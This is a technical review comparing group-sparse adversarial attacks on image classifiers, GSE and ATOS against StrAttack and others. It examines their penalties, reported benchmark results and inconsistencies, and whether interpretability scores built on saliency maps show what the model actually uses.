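StrAttack, Sparse-PGD and the group version of the Homotopy attack all require the attacker to choose a grid, a shape or a partition before the attack starts. Two newer attacks let groups form around the pixels that change first. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta introduced GSE in *Group-wise Sparse and Explainable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and presented it at ICLR in 2025. Heshmati and colleagues introduced ATOS (attack through overlapping sparsity) in October 2025. With Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD, an attacker can set an exact budget, such as two 3 × 3 patches, but with GSE or ATOS the number of changed pixels is known only at the end.

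### The penalty in GSE

GSE first selects pixels and then works out how to change them. The selection stage minimises

L(x + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂ + λ·Σᵢ √|δᵢ|

The sum of square roots is the 1/2-quasinorm penalty, which lies between the ℓ0 count and the ℓ1 norm. One change of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.63, while four changes of 0.1 have a total penalty of 1.26. The ℓ1 norm is 0.4 in both cases, and the count rises from 1 to 4. The 1/2-quasinorm is the square of the sum of square roots, and it is called a quasinorm because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but adding them gives (1, 1), which has size 4.

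The penalty isn't convex, but its proximal operator has a formula. For an element with the value q after a gradient step, and with τ for λ times the step size, the operator finds the y that minimises

½(y − q)² + τ√|y|

If |q| is at most 1.5·τ^(2/3), the answer is zero. Above this cut-off it is

y = (2/3)·q·(1 + cos(2π/3 − 2φ/3)), with φ = arccos((τ/4)·(|q|/3)^(−3/2))

For example, τ = 0.027 gives a cut-off of 0.135. The table compares the result with the proximal operators of the ℓ1 norm and the count, each set to the same cut-off.

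| Change after the gradient step | ℓ1 norm | 1/2-quasinorm | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.109 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.165 | 0.274 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.465 | 0.582 | 0.60 |

A surviving change keeps at least two thirds of its size, and large changes lose almost nothing. The ℓ1 operator subtracts 0.135 from the size of every change, including those that must stay at full size for the attack to work.

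This penalty treats every element separately, so by itself it does not encourage grouped changes. Sadiku and colleagues also point out that it tends to produce large, easily visible changes. They encourage grouping by giving each pixel its own λ, and reduce the visibility of the changes in the second stage.

### How a group grows

All pixels start with the same λ. Each iteration of the selection stage then does the following:

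1. Take a gradient step on L(x + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂.
2. Apply the proximal operator, using each pixel's own λ.
3. Add Nesterov momentum, which carries each change a little further in the direction it has just moved.
4. Make a mask with a 1 for every pixel that has changed in any channel and a 0 for the rest.
5. Blur the mask with a small Gaussian kernel, so that pixels near a change also get a value above zero.
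6. Divide each pixel's λ by 1 plus its blurred value. If the blurred value is zero, divide λ by a constant q instead, where q is at most 1.

In this example, only the second pixel in a row of five has changed. The kernel is (¼, ½, ¼), every λ starts at 1, q is 0.25, and the cut-off starts at 0.135.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
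| Blurred mask | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Divisor | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New λ | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| New cut-off | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.340 | 0.340 |

If the next gradient step changes pixel 3 by 0.12 and pixel 4 by 0.3, the attack keeps the smaller change and sets the larger one to zero. Pixel 3 then joins the mask, which lowers the penalty for pixel 4, so the group can spread one neighbour at a time.

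The constant q controls how far a group can spread. With q = 0.25, the value for CIFAR-10, pixel 4 needs seven rounds next to a changed pixel before its λ falls below the starting value again. After three rounds away from any change, a pixel has a cut-off of 2.2, which is more than its range, so the attack can effectively no longer change it. On ImageNet, q is 0.9, so one round away from any change raises λ only to 1.11, and one round next to a change more than reverses that increase. Groups on CIFAR-10 should therefore stay close to the first changed pixels, while those on ImageNet have more room to grow or move.

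The starting λ also matters because it determines which pixels change first. GSE searches for the highest λ at which the first step leaves any change, then searches for a value at which the attack succeeds.

### Changing only the selected pixels

After 30 iterations on CIFAR-10 or 50 on ImageNet, GSE selects every pixel whose λ is below its starting value. It then drops the sparsity penalty and minimises L(x + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂ over these pixels alone, using Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. After every step it sets all other pixels back to their original values. The whole attack takes 200 iterations.

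The selection includes neighbours that have never changed. In the five-pixel row, it would include pixels 1 and 3 after the first update. With the 5 × 5 kernel that Sadiku and colleagues describe, a single isolated change adds a block of 25 pixels to the selection, and the second stage will usually change all of them in every channel. So although GSE doesn't need to partition the image, the kernel probably sets a minimum size for its groups, and therefore a minimum number of changed pixels. When they attacked CIFAR-10 images using the easiest target class for each, GSE changed an average of 29.6 pixels in 1.06 clusters, which is close to one such block.

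Sadiku and colleagues call the selection stage a heuristic and have no proof that it finds the right pixels. Their convergence proof concerns the second stage, where the allowed perturbations are exactly those that are zero outside the selection. One can therefore delete the other pixels and optimise the rest without any constraint. They show that the accelerated method with resetting takes the same steps as the ordinary accelerated method on this smaller problem, so it converges in the same way. This guarantee is fairly weak for a neural network, because the standard results for accelerated gradient descent assume a convex loss.

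In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, lengthening the selection stage from 10 to 100 iterations reduced the average number of clusters from 16.3 to 4.4. The number of changed pixels stayed between 1,260 and 1,558, and the ℓ2 size hardly changed. The default of 50 iterations changed the most pixels of the ten settings, so GSE might have done better with a different length.

### GSE against the older group attacks

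Sadiku and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each. They attacked a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and the Transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. For FWnucl, they used the group version with a radius of 5. The patch count is the sliding-window count described earlier, here with an 8 × 8 window.

Homotopy was so slow that Sadiku and colleagues ran it on only 100 CIFAR-10 images. They tested SAPF on the same images but left it out of the ImageNet tests because its calculations overflowed there.

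| Attack | Untargeted: clusters | Patches | Time | Targeted: pixels | Clusters | Patches | ℓ2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 1.88 | 180 | 2.9 s | 107 | 2.56 | 301 | 1.13 | 4.1 s |
| Homotopy | 2.78 | 256 | 499 s | 113 | 4.27 | 394 | 1.05 | 754 s |
| SAPF | 4.59 | 324 | 250 s | 109 | 4.87 | 346 | 0.78 | 277 s |

All three attacks always succeeded. In the targeted setting, they changed almost the same number of pixels, but GSE grouped them into fewer clusters and patches and was about 70 to 180 times as fast as the other two. SAPF made the smallest total change. In the untargeted setting, GSE changed the fewest pixels by a clearer margin.

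The next table gives the larger targeted comparison, averaged over nine target classes per image on CIFAR-10 and ten random ones on ImageNet.

| Network | Attack | Success | Pixels | Clusters | Patches | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | GSE | 100% | 86.3 | 1.76 | 262 | 1.13 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 231 | 10.1 | 534 | 1.86 |
| | FWnucl | 85.8% | 373 | 2.52 | 564 | 2.54 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | GSE | 100% | 12,014 | 14.6 | 16,724 | 2.93 |
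| | StrAttack | 100% | 15,071 | 18.0 | 20,921 | 3.97 |
| | FWnucl | 7.3% | 19,356 | 7.58 | 26,591 | 3.17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | GSE | 100% | 2,667 | 7.72 | 4,571 | 2.87 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 8,729 | 17.2 | 13,349 | 3.50 |
| | FWnucl | 11.2% | 6,002 | 9.73 | 7,427 | 3.51 |

GSE beats StrAttack on every measure here. FWnucl has fewer clusters on ResNet-50, but only over the few images that it managed to attack.

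Sadiku and colleagues summarise these results as an increase in group sparsity of 50.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 38.4 per cent on ImageNet. Both figures are reductions in the patch count, but they have different baselines. The first compares GSE with StrAttack on ResNet-20 (262 against 534). The second compares it with FWnucl on ViT-B/16 (4,571 against 7,427), although FWnucl succeeded in only 11.2 per cent of those attacks. No single percentage describes the ImageNet result well, because the reduction varies with the baseline and the network. Against StrAttack, it is 66 per cent on ViT-B/16 and 20 per cent on ResNet-50.

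They also write that GSE's untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 change 0.5 per cent of an image's pixels, but the average was 1,629 pixels, which is 1.8 per cent of a 299 × 299 image, the size they give for ImageNet. Targeted attacks on the same network changed an average of 12,014 pixels, or 13.4 per cent of the image. With the hardest of the ten target classes, GSE changed 21,675 pixels, about a quarter of the image, which is hardly sparse even though the pixels are grouped.

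In batches of 100 images, GSE took 0.13 seconds per image for an untargeted attack on ResNet-20, compared with 0.25 for FWnucl and 0.97 for StrAttack. On ResNet-50, the times were 3.2, 9.9 and 15.2 seconds. GSE is faster partly because its second stage computes one gradient per iteration and does not handle groups.

The advantage of GSE, the attack by Sadiku and colleagues, is less clear in additional tests. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, GSE changed 73.1 pixels and StrAttack 78.9, a much narrower gap than on ResNet-20. In targeted attacks on the same network, GSE's success rate dropped to 94.8 per cent, while StrAttack's was 98.8. SAPF matched GSE's rate and changed fewer pixels (91.9 against 112), but in more patches (278 against 238). GSE therefore does not reach the perfect success rate claimed in the paper on every network.

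The lead over StrAttack also shrinks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 3. The test covered 10,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Success | Pixels | Clusters | Patches | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 98.5% | 14,246 | 9.17 | 20,990 | 13.9 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 16,163 | 13.5 | 22,097 | 13.2 |
| FWnucl | 35.1% | 26,542 | 8.83 | 25,956 | 15.6 |

On the standard ResNet-50, GSE changed 78 per cent fewer pixels than StrAttack and touched 71 per cent fewer patches. On the adversarially trained network, the reductions are 12 and 5 per cent. Even these figures may overstate GSE's advantage, because the averages leave out the 1.5 per cent of images on which GSE failed, and those were probably hard ones. Adversarial training made GSE change almost nine times as many pixels, but StrAttack only about twice as many. Attacking a robust network seems to require changing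 a large area, however the attack selects it.

Grouping the pixels did little to help perturbations transfer between networks. Sadiku and colleagues made targeted perturbations on three ImageNet networks and tested each set on the other two. GSE succeeded in 4 to 18 per cent of cases, and StrAttack and FWnucl did about as well.

### ATOS: windows that overlap

GSE rewards closeness by a rule that changes the penalty from outside. In ATOS the reward is part of the penalty. The attack minimises the classifier's loss plus a weighted sum over windows G of the image:

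Σ_G (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²)))

Heshmati and colleagues call this the overlapping smoothed ℓ0 function. An unchanged window contributes 0, and one whose change is much larger than σ contributes almost 1, so with a small σ the sum is close to the number of changed windows. The surrogate in σ-zero similarly approximates the number of changed elements.

Because the windows overlap, the number that contain a changed pixel depends on how close together the changes are. On CIFAR-10, ATOS uses 4 × 4 windows that move one pixel at a time, so a changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 of them. Changing the pixel right beside it adds only 4 windows, for a total of 20, while changing a distant pixel adds 16, for a total of 32. Away from the border, a 2 × 2 spot touches 25 windows wherever it lies, whereas in StrAttack's grid it can straddle a boundary and touch more groups.

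The derivative of the function shows how this works during the attack. The pull of an element towards zero is

(δᵢ/σ²) · Σ exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²))

where the sum runs over the windows that contain element i. A window with a strong change contributes practically nothing to this sum. Suppose a row of pixels has windows three pixels long and a strong change at pixel 3, with weak changes elsewhere. Pixel 4 lies in three windows, and two of them also contain pixel 3, so its pull towards zero is a third of what it would be in isolation. At pixel 5 it is two thirds, and at pixel 6 it has its full strength. The effect resembles GSE's blurred mask, with weak changes surviving more easily near strong ones.

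StrAttack needed a separate copy of the perturbation for every overlapping window. ATOS only needs the gradient of the sum, but this takes longer to compute as the windows get larger or move in smaller steps, so on ImageNet ATOS moves its 16 × 16 windows two pixels at a time. The attacker still has to choose the window size in advance, as with the kernel size in GSE.

### Shrinking σ

ATOS starts with a σ so large that the penalty is convex and acts much like the squared ℓ2 norm. If σ were small from the start, the penalty would be almost flat for most changes, and the attack could settle on poor windows. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and 4 × 4 windows, the rule that Heshmati and colleagues recommend gives a starting value of about 4.8. ATOS runs 200 iterations, then halves σ and continues from the current perturbation. Its main tests use ten such stages, and σ is about 0.009 in the last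 one.

A window whose change has size 0.1 contributes 0.0002 to the penalty in the first stage, 0.2 when σ has fallen to 0.15, and 1 in the last stage. The attack therefore starts with faint changes in many places and gradually drops those that help too little to offset the full penalty for a window. Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file then removes any remaining change smaller than half a level. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, ATOS doubles the weight on the classifier's loss and starts again.

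Heshmati and colleagues prove bounds on how fast the gradient of their function can change, which gives a safe step size for every σ. Using these bounds and some further conditions on the loss, they show that the attack converges to a stationary point. As with GSE, this point need not be the sparsest perturbation, or even a successful one.

An optional term softly limits the largest change. The size of its gradient on each element is proportional to exp(p·|δᵢ|), with p = 10,000. If the three largest changes are 0.0500, 0.0499 and 0.0400, their shares of the gradient are 73, 27 and 0 per cent, so the term pushes down only the changes at or very near the maximum. StrAttack and Homotopy use a fixed limit instead. Heshmati and colleagues also add a hard limit in their experiments, set to twice a value they estimate beforehand for each setting, although they present the soft term as a way to avoid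 setting a threshold.

### Elements, pixels or windows

The same function covers three kinds of attack. If each group holds one element, ATOS minimises the number of changed elements. If each group holds the three channels of a pixel, it minimises the number of changed pixels. If the groups are the overlapping windows, the attack is group-sparse.

Heshmati and colleagues compared the first two versions with PGD₀ and with GSA-SCAD, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers that gradually thins out a dense perturbation. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a small convolutional network with 79.5 per cent accuracy, using every test image it classified correctly. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 images to attack a ResNet-152 and the Transformer ViT-S/16. The table gives the averages for untargeted attacks, which succeeded on at least 99.9 per cent of the images.

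| Attack | CIFAR-10: pixels | Elements | ResNet-152: pixels | Elements | ViT-S/16: pixels | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 7 | 21 | 393 | 1,179 | 170 | 509 |
| GSA-SCAD | 15 | 21 | 503 | 548 | 142 | 165 |
| ATOS, elements | 10 | 14 | 131 | 141 | 283 | 371 |
| ATOS, pixels | 6 | 18 | 98 | 256 | 211 | 605 |

Each version of ATOS does better than the other on the count it is meant to minimize. The pixel version changed fewer pixels than GSA-SCAD and PGD₀ on the first two networks but more than both on ViT-S/16, although Heshmati and colleagues claim that it changes the fewest in nearly every case. When the target was the least likely class, it changed the fewest on all three networks, with 396 pixels on ResNet-152 against 1,338 for GSA-SCAD and 2,496 for PGD₀.

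With the soft limit, the pixel version of ATOS changed 48 pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 76 for GSA-SCAD and 113 for PGD₀. The largest change averaged about 0.03 for all three attacks, but it varied far more between images for ATOS (standard deviation 0.016) because the soft limit allows larger changes to difficult images.

The group version changed 15 pixels on CIFAR-10, 666 on ResNet-152 and 860 on ViT-S/16, two and a half to seven times as many as the pixel version.

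### The two sets of tests side by side

Heshmati and colleagues also ran GSE and three of the older group attacks, StrAttack, Homotopy and FWnucl. The next table shows both papers' untargeted results, with those of Sadiku and colleagues labelled "GSE tests" and those of Heshmati and colleagues labelled "ATOS tests". In the ATOS tests, StrAttack and Homotopy had a limit on the largest change, so the comparable row is "ATOS, limited".

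| Networks (GSE tests / ATOS tests) | Attack | GSE tests: success | Pixels | Patches | ATOS tests: success | Pixels | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-20 / small network | GSE | 100% | 41.7 | 177 | 98.6% | 29 | 150 |
| | ATOS | – | – | – | 100% | 15 | 146 |
| | ATOS, limited | – | – | – | 100% | 101 | 329 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 118 | 428 | 100% | 170 | 477 |
| | Homotopy | 100% | 55.3 | 256 | 63.0% | 309 | 374 |
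| | SAPF | 100% | 87.3 | 324 | – | – | – |
| | FWnucl | 94.6% | 460 | 594 | 78.9% | 139 | 404 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 / ResNet-152 | GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 3,428 | 98.4% | 558 | 1,392 |
| | ATOS | – | – | – | 100% | 666 | 998 |
| | ATOS, limited | – | – | – | 100% | 1,342 | 1,753 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 11,693 | 100% | 9,324 | 9,324 |
| | FWnucl | 47.4% | 13,760 | 16,345 | 65.5% | 17,663 | 19,647 |
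| ImageNet: ViT-B/16 / ViT-S/16 | GSE | 100% | 941 | 1,964 | 100% | 374 | 1,107 |
| | ATOS | – | – | – | 100% | 860 | 860 |
| | ATOS, limited | – | – | – | 100% | 1,249 | 1,715 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 3,589 | 8,152 | 100% | 6,111 | 9,581 |
| | FWnucl | 57.9% | 7,515 | 9,152 | 86.1% | 16,734 | 18,956 |

The papers consistently report that GSE changes far fewer pixels and patches than StrAttack and FWnucl, and the ATOS tests show comparable results for ATOS. Neither GSE nor ATOS is clearly better. ATOS changes half as many pixels as GSE on CIFAR-10, but GSE changes fewer on both ImageNet networks. ATOS changes fewer patches in every test, though the difference on CIFAR-10 is small (146 against 150).

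When the target was the least likely class, ATOS changed fewer pixels than GSE on CIFAR-10 (52 against 75) and ResNet-152 (1,957 against 2,953), but more on ViT-S/16 (2,644 against 2,325). Heshmati and colleagues write that their group attack does better on pixels in most cases, but it leads in only three of the six comparisons. ATOS's lead in patches is larger with this target, at 2,261 against 5,830 on ResNet-152. In these attacks, GSE succeeded on 98.7 to 99.7 per cent of the images and FWnucl on 14.4 to 45.3 per cent.

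Speed does not settle the matter either. ATOS was about five times as fast as GSE on CIFAR-10 and slower on both ImageNet networks.

Some of the patch counts also look wrong. On ViT-S/16, ATOS has 860 changed pixels and 860 patches. A solid block of 29 × 29 pixels, about the most compact arrangement possible, touches 36 × 36 = 1,296 positions of an 8 × 8 window unless it lies close to the border. The two averages could be equal only if the changes filled the corners of nearly every image, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. If the true patch count is near 1,300, ATOS no longer has the lowest count on this network, because GSE has 1,107. StrAttack on ResNet-152 also has identical pixel and patch counts.

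### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from the networks. In tests by its developers, GSE needed 42 pixels on one CIFAR-10 network and 73 on another, and on ImageNet it needed half as many pixels for a VGG19 as for a ResNet-50. No network appears in both papers, so the difference between 1,629 and 558 pixels is little evidence of who ran GSE better.

The targets also differ. Sadiku and colleagues define the worst case as the hardest of nine or ten target classes for each image, while Heshmati and colleagues use the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. GSE changed 21,675 pixels on ResNet-50 under the first definition and 2,953 on ResNet-152 under the second, even though the least likely of 1,000 classes should be at least as hard a target as the worst of ten random ones. FWnucl failed on every ImageNet image under the first definition and succeeded on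 up to 45.3 per cent under the second. The requirement to succeed with all ten targets explains part of FWnucl's complete failure, but the gap for GSE must come mostly from the networks or the settings.

Each side also tuned its own attack with care. Sadiku and colleagues searched for the GSE settings that gave the fewest pixels and clusters at full success, but ran StrAttack and Homotopy with values their developers had recommended for other networks. Heshmati and colleagues state that they searched for good settings for every attack and relaxed them for images on which an attack had failed. This fits their results for GSE and StrAttack, but not those for FWnucl and Homotopy. Enlarging FWnucl's radius further would have raised its success rate above 14.4 per cent, since Kazemi and colleagues had brought robust networks close to zero accuracy that way. FWnucl is a fixed-budget attack, so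 its result at a single radius in a table of minimum-norm attacks mostly reflects the choice of radius.

Homotopy's low success rate has a similar explanation. It always succeeded in the GSE tests and in those of its own developers, who allowed each element to change by up to 0.05. In the ATOS tests its largest change averaged 0.029, so the limit there may have been too tight. If its pixel counts cover only successful attacks, the failures also distort those counts.

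Measuring success by patch count favours ATOS in one respect, because the patch count is a count of overlapping windows and ATOS minimises a smoothed count of overlapping windows of a different size. GSE does not optimise such a count. It minimises the ℓ2 norm after selecting its pixels, and Heshmati and colleagues do not report that norm in their comparison with GSE.

Their tables compare GSE only with ATOS without a limit on the strength of its changes. With the limit, ATOS changed more pixels and touched more patches than GSE on all three networks. GSE's changes are not necessarily much stronger. In tests by GSE's developers on ResNet-50, its changes had an ℓ2 size of 1.50 over 1,629 pixels, which is typically about 0.02 per element. The largest change made by the limited ATOS on ResNet-152 averaged 0.026. A fair test would use the same network and the same strength of change for both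 attacks and count pixels and patches.

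## What the perturbations explain about the model

The papers on StrAttack, GSE and ATOS all claim that grouped perturbations are easier to interpret than scattered ones, but "easier to interpret" can mean three things. The changes may fall on inputs the model is sensitive to. They may fall on what a person would call the object in the picture. Or they may give a counterfactual explanation, showing what would have to be different for the model to choose another class.

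Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. Suppose a classifier recognises ships mainly by the water around them. An attack that changes only the water alters the pixels the classifier relies on, but it leaves the ship unchanged, and the altered water need not resemble anything from the new class.

### The interpretability score

Xu and colleagues introduced a score for the claim about sensitivity, and both Sadiku and colleagues and Heshmati and colleagues adopted it. It uses the adversarial saliency map of the original image, which here gives high values to inputs whose increase would raise the target class's logit and lower the true class's. A mask B is 1 where the map exceeds a threshold ν and 0 elsewhere. The interpretability score is

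IS(δ) = ‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

For example, the perturbation (3, 4, 0, 0) has an ℓ2 size of 5. If the mask keeps only the second entry, the remaining size is 4 and the score is 0.8. If it keeps only the first, the score is 0.6. The two scores add up to more than 1 because only the squares of ℓ2 sizes add up. A score of 0.8 therefore means that 64 per cent of the squared size lies inside the mask.

The score depends on the threshold ν. If the saliency map is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the second entry and gives a score of 0.8. A threshold of 0.25 also keeps the first entry and raises the score to 1. The papers set ν at a percentile of the map's values and plot the score over a range of percentiles.

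These curves need a baseline, because even a perturbation unrelated to the map scores well above zero. If it changes all inputs equally, its score is the square root of the fraction of inputs in the mask.

| Threshold | Inputs in the mask | Score of an even perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 70% | 0.84 |
| 50th percentile | 50% | 0.71 |
| 70th percentile | 30% | 0.55 |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 0.32 |

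The table assumes that all values in the map differ, but the map is zero wherever an input fails either sign condition. If only a quarter of the inputs meet both conditions, every threshold from the 30th to the 75th percentile is zero. These thresholds then all give the same mask, and an even perturbation scores 0.5 at each one.

### Agreement that is partly built in

Most of these attacks use the same kind of derivatives as the saliency map, so their perturbations must partly agree with it. For example, if an attack takes one gradient step to raise the target class's logit relative to the true class's, each input changes in proportion to the difference between the two logits' derivatives with respect to that input.

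| Input | Derivative of target class | Derivative of true class | Change in the step | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |

Increasing input 1 raises the target class's score and lowers the true class's, so input 1 gets a high value in the saliency map and a change nine times as large as that of input 2. An attack that starts with such a step will tend to change the inputs with high values in the map, whatever the model uses to recognise the object. This applies especially to GSE, because it first selects the pixels with the largest derivatives at the original image.

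The score can also penalize changes that help the attack. Lowering input 3 helps as much as raising input 1, but the map includes only inputs that help when raised, so the change to input 3 counts as misplaced. The whole step scores 0.9/√(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.81) = 0.70, although it follows the derivatives exactly. The score also ignores the direction of a change, so lowering input 1 would count as much as raising it, even though lowering it would hinder the attack.

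Comparing StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack is still fair, since both use gradients and so benefit from the overlap. This reasoning does not extend to comparisons with a random search that uses no derivatives.

### The reported scores

StrAttack scored higher than Carlini and Wagner's attack at thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile. Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement does not look significant, but point out that StrAttack changes far fewer pixels.

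Sadiku and colleagues compared targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 and on two ImageNet networks, ViT-B/16 and VGG19. They report that GSE scored higher than StrAttack and FWnucl, especially at high thresholds, and that all three group attacks scored higher than PGD₀ and Sparse-RS. They cite SparseFool as one of the sparse attacks in their experiments, but their graphs show Sparse-RS instead.

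The graphs have no accompanying table of values, and their score axes are marked only at 0.4 and 0.6. An evenly spread perturbation would also score in this region for most of the paper's thresholds, from the 50th to the 90th percentile. GSE may well do better than its competitors, but without a random baseline it is unclear how much of any attack's score reflects a good choice of pixels.

The low scores of Sparse-RS also raise doubts about what the score measures. Sparse-RS keeps only changes that lower the margin, so the pixels it changes do affect the model's answer. Derivatives predict the effect of such large changes poorly, so a low score can mean that the derivatives missed an important pixel.

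The ATOS results are similar. When the target was the least likely class, the version of ATOS that limits the strength of changes scored higher than StrAttack on every network Heshmati and colleagues tested. The Homotopy attack scored about as well as ATOS on CIFAR-10, the only data set on which they ran it.

A more direct test would undo all the changes outside the mask and check whether the classifier still misclassifies the image. If so, changing only the marked inputs would be enough for the attack to succeed, which a high score alone does not show.

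### Class activation maps

Xu and colleagues also used a map that doesn't come from the derivatives of single pixels. A class activation map (CAM) shows which regions of an image contribute to a class's logit. It applies to convolutional networks whose last convolutional layer feeds into an average over all positions. Each unit k in that layer has an activation fₖ[i, j] at every position of a coarse grid, and a weight wₖ for the class in question. The map is

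CAM[i, j] = Σₖ wₖ·fₖ[i, j]

Suppose the grid is 2 × 2 and there are two units. The first has activations (4, 2; 0, 0) and a weight of 0.5 for "ostrich", and the second has activations (0, 0; 1, 0) and a weight of −1. The map is (2, 1; −1, 0), so the top of the image is evidence for an ostrich and the lower left corner is evidence against it. The average of the map, 0.5, is the logit for "ostrich", apart from any constant the network adds. Enlarging the map to the size of the image allows the two to be compared.

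Xu and colleagues computed the interpretability score from the map of the true class instead of the saliency map. Over 500 ImageNet images, StrAttack scored 0.77 and Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 0.65. Squaring these scores gives the share of the perturbation's squared size that lay in the marked regions, which was 59 per cent for StrAttack and 42 per cent for the other attack. This is better evidence than the saliency scores because the class map is less directly related to the derivatives the attack uses. However, a perturbation spread evenly over the image would also score 0.65 if the marked regions covered 42 per cent of it.

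Other pictures contain both the original object and the target, such as a pug and a street sign. In these, the attacks weakened the map of the true class in its most important region and strengthened the target's map where the target appears. Some change of this kind is inevitable, because the maps average to the logits and a successful attack has to reverse the order of the logits. The location of the changes is more informative, but StrAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack had similar effects here, so these effects did not require grouping the pixels.

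A class activation map shows which parts of the picture the model relies on, and these may differ from the parts a person would call the object. Testing whether they differ requires outlines drawn by people. Boreiko and colleagues used such outlines of ImageNet objects to measure how strongly their perturbations concentrate on the object, and the hand-drawn boxes in the tests of SAIF served the same purpose.

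### Whether the maps depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal nothing about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. If the maps hardly differ, they cannot explain what the network has learned.

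Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that the methods that failed had done very well on other quality measures. A high score on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful to the model.

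This objection is weaker against the maps used to judge sparse attacks. Plain derivatives, which the adversarial saliency map is built from, passed both tests. Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation maps, also passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the maps from every method that leaves the derivatives unmodified changed when the weights were randomised. However, these studies did not test the adversarial saliency map, which multiplies two derivatives and discards inputs with the wrong signs.

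Passing the weight test is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because it shows only that the map depends on the trained weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new type of Transformer, finds large changes in the maps, and concludes that the marked regions are what the model sees. This conclusion does not follow, because a map could change completely with the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

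The warning about judging saliency maps by eye applies more directly to sparse attacks. For some saliency methods, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the shape of a bird in the maps after randomising several blocks of the network. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A perturbation that follows the outline of an animal may likewise reflect the edges in the photograph more than what the network has learned. One could check this by running StrAttack, GSE or ATOS on a network trained on shuffled labels and comparing the scores, but the evidence for these attacks includes no such test.

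### Patterns that people cannot read

In 2019, Ilyas and co-workers proposed that ordinary networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but look like noise to people and are easy to disturb. If so, an accurate picture of what such a network responds to may look meaningless to people. Sadiku and colleagues argue that grouped perturbations bring the model's view of an image closer to a person's, but on this account the perturbations look tidier because of the group penalty, not because of how the network sees the image.

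Heshmati and colleagues accept this account. They observe that when ATOS attacks an ordinary network, its perturbations fall only partly on the object. They conclude that the attack follows how the model perceives the image and that such networks lack interpretability. This is consistent with a high interpretability score, which measures agreement with the model's derivatives, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the perturbations make sense to people.

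Their best example is an attack on the Transformer ViT-S/16, whose image patches measure 16 × 16 pixels. They altered a photograph of a chickadee so that the network labelled it "vacuum", and the changed pixels followed the patch grid. This pattern probably comes from the network, because it appeared even in the versions of ATOS that penalise single elements or pixels. The group version alone would be weaker evidence, since its penalty uses windows the same size as the patches and could have produced the pattern itself.

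This is only one image, and Heshmati and colleagues do not measure how closely the changes follow the grid across their test set. Even if the pattern is general, it may result only from the network's architecture. A Transformer with random weights divides the image into the same patches, so an attack on it might show the same grid.

### Attacks as counterfactual explanations

Boreiko and colleagues produce counterfactual images as in a targeted attack, by maximising the probability of a chosen class within a fixed perturbation budget. They require that the model assign the new image to that class, and that the image differ from the original in only a few places and look real.

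An attack on an ordinary network usually meets only the first requirement. Boreiko and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and reached high confidence in the new class without adding any of that class's features. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) shows an attack that produced only fine-grained noise, and *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) calls plain attacks impractical for networks without robust training. After adversarial training, a small meaningless pattern no longer suffices, and the attack has to add something that resembles the target.

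These results are at odds with some of the examples for StrAttack, which come from ordinary networks. Xu and colleagues see a unicycle frame in the changes to an image of an ostrich, and parts of a 3 in the changes that turn a 4 into a 3. The resemblance is plausible for digits, which consist of a few strokes. The unicycle appears in a heat map of 23 × 23 blocks, where it is easy to read a shape into a few bright squares.

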